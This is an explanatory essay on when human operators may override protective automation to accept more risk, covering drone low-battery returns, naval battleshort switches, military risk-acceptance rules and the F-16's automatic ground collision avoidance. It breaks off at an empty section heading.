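# Overriding an autonomous system to accept more risk for the mission

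## When a human has reason to accept more risk than the machine

Nearly all autonomous systems, meaning machines that carry out a task without step-by-step human control, have some protective routine for when things go wrong. The most familiar one on a drone is flying home when the battery is low. Fire services fly camera drones along rivers to look for missing people, and a drone on such a search will turn back by itself when it has only just enough charge to get home. Usually everyone wants it to do so. But suppose the operator has just noticed a patch of orange under the trees on the far bank, about the colour of the missing person's jacket. Four more minutes over that spot could show whether the person is there, but the drone might then not make it back.

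In *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) describe DroneResponse, a system they were developing with emergency responders, in which several drones search together under human supervision. When a drone's battery runs low, DroneResponse first shows an alert on the screen and eventually starts the drone's return. A responder can forbid the return if the drone is doing something critical.

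The *operator* is the person who supervises the system during the mission, either on board or remotely. The *default action* is what the system will do if no human intervenes, which here is to fly home. An *override* is any human act that replaces, blocks or suspends that action.

People can decide on an override before the event and store it as a mode, a setting or a sequence of commands. Agrawal and colleagues took one example of such an *advance override* from discussions with the US Navy about sailors who fall overboard. If a drone finds the sailor and no other drone or rescue crew is near, its return function switches off automatically. The drone stays until its battery runs out, then comes down on the water and serves as a beacon for the searchers. Somebody accepted the loss of that drone before any sailor fell in. Staying is now the default, so a human at the scene who wants the drone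 back has to override the system in the direction of caution.

### Safety risk and mission risk

*Safety risk* is the chance and severity of harm to people, equipment or surroundings. *Mission risk* is the chance and consequences of failing to achieve the mission's purpose. By turning for home, the drone lowers the safety risk to itself and to anyone it might fall on, but it raises the mission risk, in this case the risk to a person lying under some trees.

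Holden (2001), in *Qualifying Risk*, a report on shipboard systems for the US Navy, makes much the same distinction. He grades safety hazards by probability and by severity, from negligible (no injury or damage) to catastrophic (death or destruction). He assesses mission risk by how a failure would affect the mission, how often it is likely to occur and how long the crew would need to restore the system. He is concerned with equipment that breaks, but mission risk also has to include failures caused by a protective function that works as designed, as when a drone flies home on low battery and the search fails. Holden comes close to this point when he describes battleshort, a naval mode that bypasses safety interlocks to keep equipment running, as a way to accept limited damage to prevent a greater loss.

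The two risks do not always trade off against each other. A drone that crashes into the river can no longer search, and Holden remarks that any safety problem suggests a mission problem as well. The harm from a delay also depends on how much time the mission allows. In Holden's example, a Tomahawk cruise missile mission may take an hour or more, so a ten-minute repair may do no harm, while an air defence mission may be over in a few minutes. Similarly, a drone crew surveying farmland loses almost nothing by taking ten minutes to swap a battery, but a person in cold water may not survive that delay in a search.

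### A break-even rule

Let V be the value of success and L the cost of losing the drone. Compared with going home, staying adds q to the chance of success and r to the chance of loss. The expected gain from staying is then q × V and the expected cost is r × L, so the operator should continue if

q × V > r × L.

This example uses q = 0.30, r = 0.08 and L = 1, which makes the drone the unit of value. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real search.

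| Mission | V | q × V | r × L | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine survey | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | Go home |
| Missing person | 10 | 3.00 | 0.08 | Continue |

The drone, the battery and the odds are the same in both rows. With these odds, the decision changes at V = 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27, and one mission is far below that value while the other is far above it.

The rule also shows which numbers are worth disputing. In the missing-person case, staying would be worthwhile even if the drone were certain to be lost, since 3.00 is more than 1, so there is no need to argue about the exact state of the battery. The value of q is worth arguing about because it is the *added* chance of success, which shrinks quickly if a boat crew is about to pass the same trees or a second drone with a full battery is two minutes behind. Once q drops below 0.008, the drone should return even though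 a person is missing.

The rule can be rearranged to give the highest tolerable r as q × V / L, so doubling the possible loss halves the risk worth taking. Holden gives a similar relation for ships, in which the acceptable probability of mission failure is inversely proportional to the value of what would be lost. That relation sets a target for engineers to meet before the ship sails and has no term for what a gamble might gain. An operator whose machine has a low battery is choosing between two gambles and needs to weigh possible gains as well as losses.

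L is easy to set too low. If a fire service ditches its only drone today, it has nothing to fly tomorrow, and the price of a replacement does not include that loss.

### Three reasons to override

An operator may want to keep the drone on station because they value the mission differently, because they know a fact the system lacks, or because they think the system has malfunctioned. These reasons look the same from the outside because the operator presses the same button, but they affect different terms of the inequality, and each calls for different information on the screen.

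The first reason is the mission's value, V, which the software that sends a drone home typically leaves out. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the documentation for an open-source drone autopilot, describes one such calculation. The autopilot estimates the time needed to get back, including climb, descent and landing, adds a safety margin, and starts the return when the remaining flight time falls to that total. The trigger point is the same whether the drone is over a potato field or a drowning man. An operator who overrides because of the mission's value can accept every number in this estimate and still disagree about what is worth risking. They need a good idea of r and of what a loss would involve. Software that DJI, the Chinese drone maker, offers to app developers supplies part of this. It can show the largest radius from which the aircraft can still get home safely,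 calculated from altitude, distance, battery charge and other data. Beyond that radius the drone may have to land on the way, but the operator still has to guess how fast the danger grows.

Suppose the operator knows that a rescue boat is moored 200 metres downstream and that the drone can land on its deck. The true r is then far lower than the estimate implies. PX4 measures the way back to the home position or, with one of its return settings, to the nearest eligible rally point (an alternative landing place) if that is quicker. Its calculation leaves out a boat that nobody entered into the plan. A battery percentage is little use to this operator, who needs to see which landing place, route and margin the system assumed. Sometimes it is better to supply the missing fact and let the system recalculate than to override it. DroneResponse allows for this when a drone decides whether to call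 for a flotation device. The drone compares the rescue boat's arrival time with the delivery time, and people on the boat can correct the arrival time or see from the video that the victim is already safe on a rock.

An operator who suspects a malfunction needs evidence from a source other than the suspect part, such as the raw voltage, the current draw or the reading from another battery. PX4 typically calculates remaining flight time from the state of charge, the battery's capacity and the average current, and the user has to enter some of these values by hand. A bad entry could send a healthy drone home early. Engineers call this a *nuisance activation*, a protective action taken when there was no real danger or well before it was needed. But if PX4 has no estimate of remaining flight time, which can happen when nobody has entered the battery capacity, it never triggers the return that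 accounts for distance, and it gives no warning. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence that the battery has enough charge.

Suspicion is probably the most dangerous of these reasons to get wrong, because someone who wrongly dismisses the warning sets r close to zero, while someone who values the mission highly still believes the warning and watches the battery. Suspicion can still be well founded, and sometimes people can act on it early. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that an operator might withdraw some of a drone's permissions when it flies in weather that its vision model was not properly trained for.

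An *informed override*, whatever the reason for it, is one made by a person who knows what the default action protects against and the likely consequences of overriding it. Those consequences can depend on details of the aircraft's design. According to *Critically Low Battery*, a page by Inspired Flight Technologies on its IF800 Tomcat drone, the aircraft starts for home at 15 per cent charge, and if the pilot switches it out of the return, the automatic return will not start again. According to DJI's (2025) manual for the Matrice 400, a pilot can also cancel that aircraft's return, but it will still land automatically once it has only enough charge to descend. Cancelling the return therefore gives up different protections on the two aircraft, which a pilot moving from one to the other may not realise.

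### Risk to people who have not agreed to it

The rule adds up gains and losses without regard to whose they are. This does little harm when only the drone is at risk, because the fire service that wants the search also owns the drone. It matters more when the drone flies over a campsite. If a falling drone has a one in four chance of killing a camper, and that death is given a weight of 10, the same as finding the missing person, L rises from 1 to 3.5 and r × L from 0.08 to 0.28. That is still far below 3.00, so the rule still strongly favours staying. But the campers, who gain nothing from the search and may not know about it, now bear a 2 per cent chance that one of them dies.

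One reply is that the total expected harm and benefit is still what matters. A 30 per cent chance of a rescue may justify a 2 per cent chance of a death, and a fire engine at speed imposes some danger on everyone in the street. This argument has some force, but it supports a public rule about how much danger a rescue may impose, which the campers might have accepted beforehand as people who could one day go missing themselves. It gives much less support to the private judgement of an operator who badly wants to find someone, since the freedom to risk one's own equipment does not include consenting to danger on a stranger's behalf.

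The inequality therefore needs a limit on the risk to outsiders that holds however large V is, much as some planning software lets its user cap the chance of failure before it looks for the best route. Drone software already has crude limits of this kind. PX4 users can draw an outer boundary, and in one framework that many countries use to approve complex flights, a drone that crosses such a boundary typically has its flight terminated. The controllers shut down and the drone descends, perhaps under a parachute. This sacrifices the drone to protect people outside the boundary, whatever it was looking for.

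It also needs a *risk acceptance authority*, the person or office entitled to accept a stated level of risk on behalf of those who bear it. Armed forces tie this authority to rank, but a volunteer with a drone on a riverbank may not know who holds it.

### What the operator must be able to do

A person with the authority to decide may still be unable to decide well. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person overseeing an AI system can reliably reduce its risks only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They were writing about high-risk AI under European law, in fields such as hiring, university admissions and robotics, but these conditions apply to the drone with little change.

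*Causal power* means that the person's act can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Some drone overrides are borderline cases. PX4 holds the aircraft in place for a set delay before most of its protective actions, so that the user has time to notice and override. Moving the control sticks during that delay does not count as an override, and the user usually has to switch flight modes instead. A trained pilot can do this with one switch, but a novice may not know to do it and may lose the time moving the sticks. On the Matrice 400, the pilot cannot cancel the final landing but can steer the aircraft and change its rate of descent, which is enough to land on the gravel instead of in the river.

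*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what the risks and benefits are, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect. The operator in the search needs to know that V is high and that q is not tiny, but needs only a rough idea of the rest.

*Self-control* means that the person can choose any of the available courses and carry it through. A split-second reflex on a stop button still counts as self-controlled on this account, but exhaustion, boredom or absorption in the task can take self-control away. An experiment at ISAE, the French aerospace institute, resembled the search drone case but used a ground robot. The operator was steering it by hand to identify a target when a simulated battery failure sent it back towards base. The battery icon turned from green to orange, the mode indicator blinked and changed from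 manual to supervised, and the words "Return to base" appeared. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, report that the conflict led to perseveration (continuing an action that no longer fits the situation) and attentional tunnelling (fixating on one thing at the expense of everything else). Eye-tracking showed that the four participants who coped had looked at the battery icon and at least one of the other two changes.

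So some people did not take in information that was on the screen. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the four conditions, distinguishes between whether information is available, whether the person detects it, and whether they then interpret it correctly. Detection can be improved. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay found that "cognitive countermeasures", interventions meant to break an operator's fixation, efficiently reduced excessive focus among people controlling ground robots.

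*Fitting intentions* are the hardest condition to reconcile with a decision to take more risk, because Sterz and colleagues define oversight by its aim of reducing risk, and an operator who keeps a failing drone in the air adds to it. The definition still leaves room for this decision, because the overseer must give suitable weight to the interests of users and other stakeholders. The missing person and the campers are both stakeholders, so an operator who forgets the campers fails this condition even if the search succeeds. Sterz and colleagues also warn about role conflicts, such as that of a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and police the fairness of the selection. A drone operator with orders to find someone and to keep the public safe faces a similar conflict. Paperwork can also discourage overrides, since people who must file a report after each one may leave a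 bad default alone.

If any of these conditions fails, the human may still take the blame. Gaube and colleagues describe badly designed oversight as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

### Consent mode and veto mode

A distracted operator loses either the drone or the missing person, depending on what the system does when they don't respond. In *consent mode* the system acts only after a human approves, while in *veto mode* it acts unless a human stops it in time.

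One aircraft can use both modes. The Matrice 400 uses veto mode when it has only enough charge to reach home. A prompt appears with a countdown, and the return begins if the pilot confirms it or does nothing. The aircraft uses consent mode at the end of the return if its sensors show that the ground below is unsuitable for landing, and it hovers until the pilot confirms. This division makes sense because a return that waited for approval would fail when the pilot was too absorbed in a patch of orange to respond, and a landing on bad ground may be impossible to undo. However, the drone uses up the last of its battery while it hovers waiting for consent.

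DroneResponse gives the operator a say in how much autonomy a drone has. A drone with low autonomy asks a human to confirm that it has found a victim before it starts tracking, while one with higher autonomy starts tracking immediately and broadcasts the sighting to the other drones. Agrawal and colleagues expect operators to grant a drone more autonomy as they come to trust it based on its record of correct sightings.

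How useful a veto is depends on how much time the pilot has to use it. DJI's older Mavic Pro model gave the pilot a ten-second countdown. That is enough time to press a button but very little to estimate q, r, V and L from scratch. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to epistemic access and, in extreme cases, to causal power. A countdown like this suits a pilot who decided before take-off what the search was worth. If the radio link drops, the pilot has no veto, and the aircraft follows whatever setting somebody chose for that event.

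The same four questions apply to a search drone, a warship's radar or a driverless taxi: what the system does if nobody intervenes, what a human can change, what that human learns before having to choose, and who may decide in the time available. For the drone, manuals largely answer the first three. In the river search that Agrawal and colleagues describe, a drone commander checks that the drone has enough battery to go on tracking, and an incident commander confirms the sighting and sends the boat. Different people are best placed to judge r and V, and a countdown like the Mavic Pro's would leave them ten seconds to talk.

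## Battleshort: keeping equipment running past its safety limits

A drone pilot who cancels a return overrules one decision about one flight, but naval crews can set some equipment, before anything goes wrong, to keep running even if it overheats. Engineers call this *battleshort*. NATO's *Glossary of Terms and Definitions Concerning the Safety and Suitability for Service* (2002) defines it as the capability to bypass certain safety features so that they don't interrupt a mission. Its two examples are thermal protection and circuit overload protection.

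The usual explanation of the name "battleshort" is that crews shorted fuses before combat, connecting a conductor across each fuse so that the current flowed around it. A fuse protects a circuit by melting when the current is too high, which breaks the circuit. If the fuse is shorted, the current keeps flowing and heats the wiring and components behind the fuse instead. Later equipment has a switch for the same purpose.

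### An overheating computer

*Electronics Technician, Volume 6* (Maynard, 1997), a US Navy training manual, describes how battleshort works on shipboard computers. The large ones process data from radars, display consoles and fire control systems. If the cooling fails or an internal assembly breaks down, a computer can overheat. Normally an interlock, a safety device that prevents operation under unsafe conditions, cuts the power when the temperature passes the limit. If the battleshort switch is on, it bypasses the interlock and the computer keeps running. Some computers also have a horn that warns the crew of the high temperature.

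The switch does not cool the computer. The crew may finish the engagement and repair the cooling afterwards, with only a shorter life for some components. But a component may also burn out, which stops the computer anyway and means it needs replacement parts as well as time to cool. In the worst case, there is a fire. An overheated computer can also produce wrong results before it fails, which could be worse than no results if the crew is using them to aim a weapon.

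The break-even rule for the search drone applies here too. The gain from keeping an overheating computer running depends on how much it adds to the chance of success, which can vary a lot between ships. Maynard describes a combat direction system with four processors that can still perform its basic mission after losing one. The crew of such a ship may lose little by letting one overheating processor shut down, whereas a shutdown could end the defence of a ship that has only one. Heat damage also tends to build up over time, so battleshort suits an air defence mission of a few minutes better than a task that lasts for hours.

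### Which protections go and which stay

A crew can't tell from the word "battleshort" which protections the switch removes. A US Army manual for a generator that powers a radar, *TM 9-6115-669-13&P*, lists them. With battleshort on, the generator keeps running through faults in battery charging, oil pressure, engine temperature, voltage and generator temperature. It still shuts down if the frequency is wrong or the generator is overloaded. Overload protection is one of the two examples in NATO's definition of what battleshort bypasses, so a soldier who relied on that definition would wrongly expect this generator to keep running through an overload.

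The manual gives no reason for this division. Protecting the radar from harmful generator power would not fully explain it, because battleshort ignores bad voltage, which can also harm a radar.

A related manual, *TM 9-6115-668-13*, explains how the bypass circuit works. Normally a serious fault triggers a chain of relays (electrically operated switches), which opens the main contactor, a heavy switch that disconnects the generator's output. Battleshort energises a separate relay, K11, that stops certain faults from opening the contactor. The fault lights still work, so a soldier at the control cabinet can see that the generator is too hot and that battleshort is on, while the radar still has power.

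This arrangement still gives the operator much of the information they need. A cruder bypass, such as disconnecting the temperature sensor, would also keep the machine running but would leave the crew unaware of the danger. Even with the lights, the crew has to judge how long the generator will last, because a lamp that shows only "too hot" doesn't indicate the time to failure.

On the radar generator, battleshort normally comes on automatically during certain phases of the radar's operation, when the power supply must be especially reliable. A soldier can also turn it on by hand, but the manual cautions against doing so for more than short periods because it could damage the generator. The designers chose which phases justify the danger, so nobody at the generator makes that decision when battleshort comes on automatically.

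### An override that judges no single decision

Battleshort is the simplest kind of override because it suspends a class of protections without anyone judging whether a particular shutdown is right. Crews usually turn it on in advance, for example at the start of an engagement, when they don't know whether a fault will occur, which fault it will be or how bad it will get. They can know what the mission is worth and which protections they have given up, but they can only guess at the chance of damage.

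A crew can also wait until the horn sounds to turn the switch on, if the equipment gives them enough warning before it shuts down. They then know that the danger is real and may be able to find its cause. But somebody has to notice the horn, understand it and reach the switch in the middle of a fight.

An override set in advance also has to end. If a sailor forgets to turn battleshort off after an engagement, the computer has no thermal protection in harbour, where a shutdown would do almost no harm, and a cooling failure at night could destroy it. A lamp can remind the crew that battleshort is on, but only if someone looks at it. The Army's automatic arrangement partly solves this by tying battleshort to a phase of operation, although a soldier who turns it on by hand must also turn it off by hand. A timer could also turn battleshort off, but it might do so in the middle of a battle.

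Crews may also be tempted to use battleshort outside combat. If a faulty sensor shuts a computer down every few days, the switch is a quick way to stop the nuisance shutdowns, but it also removes the protection against real overheating. Maynard writes that the need to run a computer in this condition "usually only exists under battle conditions". A technician who wants to finish a training exercise has a much weaker reason to risk the equipment.

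### Grading the hazard

The US Department of Defense grades such hazards with MIL-STD-882E, its standard for system safety, which it issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. Engineers first assign each hazard a severity:

- *Catastrophic* includes death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million.
- *Critical* includes permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million but less than $10 million.
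- *Marginal* includes an injury that costs someone one or more working days, or a loss of at least $100,000 but less than $1 million.
- *Negligible* covers smaller injuries and losses.

The standard also has categories for environmental damage at each level. Engineers then estimate how likely the harm is over the life of the item and read the risk level from a matrix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
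|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A risk's level determines who may accept it. Under the Department's 2020 engineering rules, the program manager, who runs the system's development, can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks must go to a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and high risks must go to the component acquisition executive, the top acquisition official of a military service or other component. A representative of the future users must also formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

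Suppose heat could destroy a shipboard computer worth $2 million without hurting anyone, a hazard of critical severity. Over the computer's life, there is a 2 per cent chance that it overheats in combat with battleshort on. If it does, continuing to run it has a 40 per cent chance of destroying it. The lifetime chance of losing it this way is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.008. Suppose also that there is a 50 per cent chance that it overheats at some point in its life, in or out of combat. If the crew left battleshort on permanently and nobody intervened, the chance of losing it would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. These figures are illustrative, and the table converts them to probability levels using the example ranges in the standard's appendix.

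| Use of battleshort | Lifetime chance of loss | Probability level | Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (interlock works) | 0.0005 | Remote | Medium | Program manager |
| Only in combat | 0.008 | Occasional | Serious | Program executive officer |
| Always on | 0.2 | Frequent | High | Component acquisition executive |

In this example, forgetting to turn the switch off makes the loss 25 times as likely and raises the risk to a level that the program executive officer had no authority to accept. If the fire could also kill a sailor in the compartment, the severity would be catastrophic, and the risk would be high even if battleshort were used only in combat and the probability stayed the same.

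The matrix grades safety risk but not mission risk, so it does not count what a ship might lose if its air defence computer shut down with a missile on the way. Engineers could enter the shutdown as a separate hazard, but they would need to estimate how often it would happen at such a moment. Without that entry, battleshort appears only as an added danger, and the reason for having it has to come from outside the matrix.

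### Whether acceptance in design covers a choice in combat

Suppose the program executive officer has accepted the serious risk in the example. Years later, the computer overheats during an attack, and the captain has to decide whether to keep it running. The program executive officer accepted a 0.8 per cent lifetime chance of loss, but the captain faces a 40 per cent chance from the same hazard. The lifetime figure is small mainly because the computer is unlikely to overheat in combat, and when the captain has to choose, it already has.

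There is a good argument that the earlier acceptance still covers the captain. The officer approved a switch meant to keep a hot computer running in battle, and took the 40 per cent into account. Requiring a new signature for each use would make the switch useless, because a captain under attack has no time to consult an acquisition official, who would know less about the attack anyway.

However, the acceptance depends on the assumptions behind it. The engineers may have assumed that the fire suppression system worked and the compartment was empty. If the attack has damaged that system and the compartment now holds wounded sailors, the captain faces a different and possibly catastrophic hazard that nobody accepted during design. The captain may still have command authority to run the computer, but can't rely on the earlier signature as a judgement that this danger is tolerable. Acceptance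 during design can reasonably cover having the switch and using it under stated conditions, but someone on the ship has to know those conditions and judge whether they hold.

The people who accept a risk in design are also usually not the people who bear it. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) adopts a definition of acceptable risk under which managers let a risk persist knowing that the user is exposed to it. A user representative must agree, which gives sailors some voice, but the representative may have agreed years before the sailors in the compartment joined the navy.

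### What the guides on unmanned systems provide for

The 2007 guide gives general safety principles, or "precepts", for the management, operation and design of military drones, ground robots and unmanned vessels. Its design precepts provide for human intervention mainly to reduce risk. Under one of them, an authorised person or control system should be able to abort operations and return the system to a safe state, if possible. The guide's developers reviewed more than 115 policy documents and similar texts and found no Department or service policy that addressed this precept. None of the nineteen design precepts provides for bypassing a safety feature to complete a mission.

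The guide's definition of a safe state nevertheless allows for battleshort, because a state is safe if its risk is acceptable for the current mode and environment. The Department of Defense gives the example of armed weapons, which are unsafe during transport but safe, "except to the enemy", when the system is engaging a target. By the same reasoning, running a computer without thermal protection could be safe during an attack and unsafe in harbour. The guide also calls for systems that change modes safely and verifiably and that prevent hazardous combinations of modes. A battleshort switch that stays on after the ship returns to port would not meet this requirement.

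The revised edition, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), goes somewhat further. It recommends that operators be able to take control or abort the mission where appropriate and feasible. It also recommends common controls and status displays for similar functions, including manual override, so a sailor who moves between two vessels would be less likely to misread the override switch. After a safety-significant failure, the system should enter a preconfigured safe state. If a program departs from a precept, the appropriate risk acceptance authority should review and approve the added risk. A battleshort mode that blocks the move to a safe state would seem to need this approval, unless the designers have defined continued running as the safe state in combat.

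The 2021 guide also describes "deterministic checkpoints", where a human or software reviews what the system plans to do. The reviewer decides in consent mode or veto mode, depending on the design. The Department of Defense notes that some of these decisions will depend on mission performance and others on safety. Battleshort has no such review when a fault occurs, because the crew or the designers have already decided to keep the equipment running.

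On an unmanned vessel, nobody is aboard to hear a warning horn or put out a fire. A fire can't kill a crew, so the severity may be lower than on a crewed ship, but the chance of losing the vessel may be higher. The warning has to reach an operator over a radio link, and the command to turn battleshort off has to reach the vessel the same way. If the link fails during an engagement, the vessel will keep running without its protection unless the designers have set a condition that turns battleshort off.

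## Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

A ship's crew can turn on battleshort hours before a fight, but a fighter pilot in a steep dive may have only a few seconds to decide whether to block a protective function. The *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and then gives control back. It works in veto mode, meaning it acts unless the pilot stops it.

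The automatic pull-up is meant to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, an accident in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. The pilot may have lost track of which way is up, become absorbed in a target or passed out in a tight turn. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people.

### Why warnings were not enough

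Engineers first tried visual and spoken warnings. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain why these failed. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to notice it, understand it and move the controls. An alert pilot often already knows then that the ground is close and plans to pull up a little later, so many warnings seemed pointless and pilots learned to ignore them. Pilots who were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious missed the warnings they needed. Extra training did not help, and neither total nor recent flying experience predicted who would crash.

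An autopilot needs almost no reaction time, so it can still save the aircraft when it is too late for a human to do so. By then, an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

### How the system finds the last moment

The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. On the F-16 the recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times their normal weight. The system also takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and searches a stored map of ground heights, usually over a fan-shaped area ahead that bends into the turn if the aircraft is turning. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the ground ahead.

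Finally, it lays the predicted recovery over this side view and starts the recovery if the two touch anywhere. A pilot can therefore fly straight at a mountain without triggering a recovery, as long as a 5 g pull-up would still clear it.

### Why non-interference ranks above protection

Griffin and colleagues give three requirements in order of precedence:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not cause an accident.
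2. *Do not interfere.* It must not prevent the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. *Prevent collisions* with the ground.

If two requirements conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority, and the system stays inactive if a recovery might cause harm or obstruct the mission. For example, it should not act if it can't verify which way up the aircraft is, because it might pull the aircraft into the ground.

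The second requirement ranks the mission above preventing a crash. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source version for other aircraft, interprets this to mean that the system should stay inactive unless a collision is imminent. A literal reading would rule out every recovery, since a violent pull-up interrupts whatever the pilot was doing. The paper explains that pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, and it then gives no protection. Suppose one system could prevent every ground collision but pilots turned it off for a fifth of their flying, while another could prevent 98 per cent and stayed on. If the danger were spread evenly over all flying, the first would prevent only 80 per cent. In practice it would prevent fewer, because pilots would be most likely to turn it off when flying low.

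*Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account by a former Air Force flight test engineer, gives an example of the low flying this ranking allows. He rode in the back seat of the F-16 that a US and Swedish team had used for its 1998 flight tests. The test pilot, Prosser, set the minimum altitude to 50 feet and flew at about 200 feet and 520 to 560 knots, hopping over power lines and rolling upside down to follow the far side of ridges. The system never intervened at that setting. When Prosser raised the minimum to 200 feet and flew level across a peak, it gave the aircraft a brief, mild bump.

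On the test aircraft, the pilot could accept more risk by lowering the minimum altitude before a low run, without having to override the system during it. In dives at a mountainside, none of the test pilots would set the minimum below 100 feet.

This leaves few good reasons to override a recovery once it starts. A search drone that stays over a river may be lost, but a fighter that keeps diving past the last moment it can recover will almost certainly crash. So in the break-even rule, r is close to 1, and L includes the pilot's life. The value of the mission will rarely justify an override, especially as a crash usually ends the mission too.

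A pilot might still have information that the system lacks. A navigation error could cause the system to calculate that the aircraft is beside a mountain that is actually several miles away, or a wingman could be directly above. Auto GCAS is designed only to prevent collisions with the ground, and the Air Force Research Laboratory has developed a separate system that also avoids other aircraft.

### How the override changed

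Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so the test team at first let them override the automatic recovery at any time by moving the stick. This proved dangerous in tests. Mark Skoog, the Air Force's test director, said that even the slightest override in the wrong direction sent the aircraft through its minimum altitude. In some recoveries, the aircraft lost hundreds of feet of altitude because of an override that lasted 0.3 seconds.

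A pull-up only works well when the wings are level, because in a bank some of the lift pulls the aircraft sideways. The automatic roll that levels the wings starts faster than any human can command it and can knock the pilot's head against the canopy, so the pilot could move the stick by accident. During one recovery on the demonstration flight, a data cartridge broke out of its case and flew into the back of the cockpit.

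The team responded by locking the pilot out of roll and yaw (turning the nose left or right) during a recovery, so that a small movement no longer weakened it. The pilot could still pull up harder, within the aircraft's limits. Stopping the recovery took a deliberate act: pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force. Fighter pilots, unlike novice drone pilots, can practise using the paddle switch until it becomes automatic.

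The disadvantage is that a pilot who sees a better way out, such as a turn into a valley, can't adjust the recovery and has to cancel it. That seems a reasonable trade-off, because a pilot with a better escape route would usually have taken it before the last moment, and the tests showed how much height an aircraft could lose through a wrong correction.

The Air Force kept the pilot's right to cancel a recovery, which Fabara says the pilot can do at any time. Griffin and colleagues describe flight controls that sometimes have to counteract the pilot's inputs, so the later design still distinguishes between stopping a recovery and disturbing it. Fabara adds that pilots can start a recovery themselves if they realise they are disoriented.

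### A real dive in numbers

In May 2016 a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out in a turn that reached 8.4 g. *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (The Aviationist, 2016) describes how the aircraft fell from 17,000 feet at full power while the instructor called "recover" three times over the radio. Auto GCAS took over at around 8,700 feet and 650 knots, with the nose 55 degrees below the horizon.

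A speed of 650 knots is about 1,097 feet per second. If the aircraft was travelling in the direction of its nose, its rate of descent was

1,097 × sin 55° ≈ 899 feet per second.

At that rate it would have taken 9.7 seconds to fall 8,700 feet. But the aircraft also needed room to pull out. If its speed v stays constant, the height it loses while levelling out of a dive at angle γ is

(v² / g₀) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)],

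where g₀ is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the strength of the pull-up in g. With v = 1,097 feet per second, g₀ = 32.2 feet per second squared, n = 5 and γ = 55°, this comes to about 3,800 feet. The aircraft would then have levelled out at about 4,900 feet.

VICE's *Watch This F-16's Autopilot Save an Unconscious Pilot's Life* reports a fall from 17,000 to 5,000 feet. That is close to this estimate, but partly by luck, because the calculation leaves out the time to roll level and build up to 5 g, and the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder.

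A fighter's display normally shows altitude above sea level, so the time left depended on the height of the ground. The table shows three possible heights.

| Height of ground above sea level | Time to impact with no pull-up | Longest delay before a 5 g pull-up fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 feet | 9.7 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| 2,500 feet | 6.9 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| 4,000 feet | 5.2 seconds | 1.0 second |

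The delays in the last column are slightly too long because they are calculated as if the full pull-up began instantly. The system also keeps a margin above the ground, which reduces the remaining time.

The student was unlikely to wake in time without help. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts total incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds. VICE's figures imply an average descent of more than 600 feet per second, so an aircraft would lose at least 16,800 feet in that time, almost all the height from which this dive began.

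### What a pilot can learn in five seconds

On the test aircraft, two chevrons (> <) normally appeared on the display in front of the pilot five seconds before a recovery and moved towards each other. When their points met, an X flashed and a voice called "Fly-up! Fly-up!". At the end of the recovery, the voice said "You got it!". It called "Power! Power!" if the aircraft was too slow to climb well. Engineers adjusted the pilot's displays and controls again after 2010, so production aircraft may differ in the details.

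In a dive like the one in 2016, the chevrons would have appeared about 4,500 feet above the point of recovery. A conscious pilot could tell from them how soon the aircraft was going to pull up, which is enough to prompt the pilot to pull up first. But the pilot would have no time to check the navigation position against another source or to assess the risk of cancelling the recovery.

Even this simple display can distract a pilot. Prosser removed the chevrons for his low-level run, where the ground was always close and they might have kept appearing.

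Pilots therefore have to learn most of what they need for an informed override before they take off. They need to know that the roll will be violent, that the stick will not respond normally and that even a brief cancellation can use up the remaining height. They also need a rule for when to cancel, for example if they can see open sky where the system predicts a mountain. Missile defence crews also have to prepare for decisions they will make in seconds.

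Pilots also need to know when they have no protection. The test system went into standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear, because a landing aircraft has to approach the ground. It also switched off when the air-refuelling door was open or the pilot selected alternate flaps.

### The record so far

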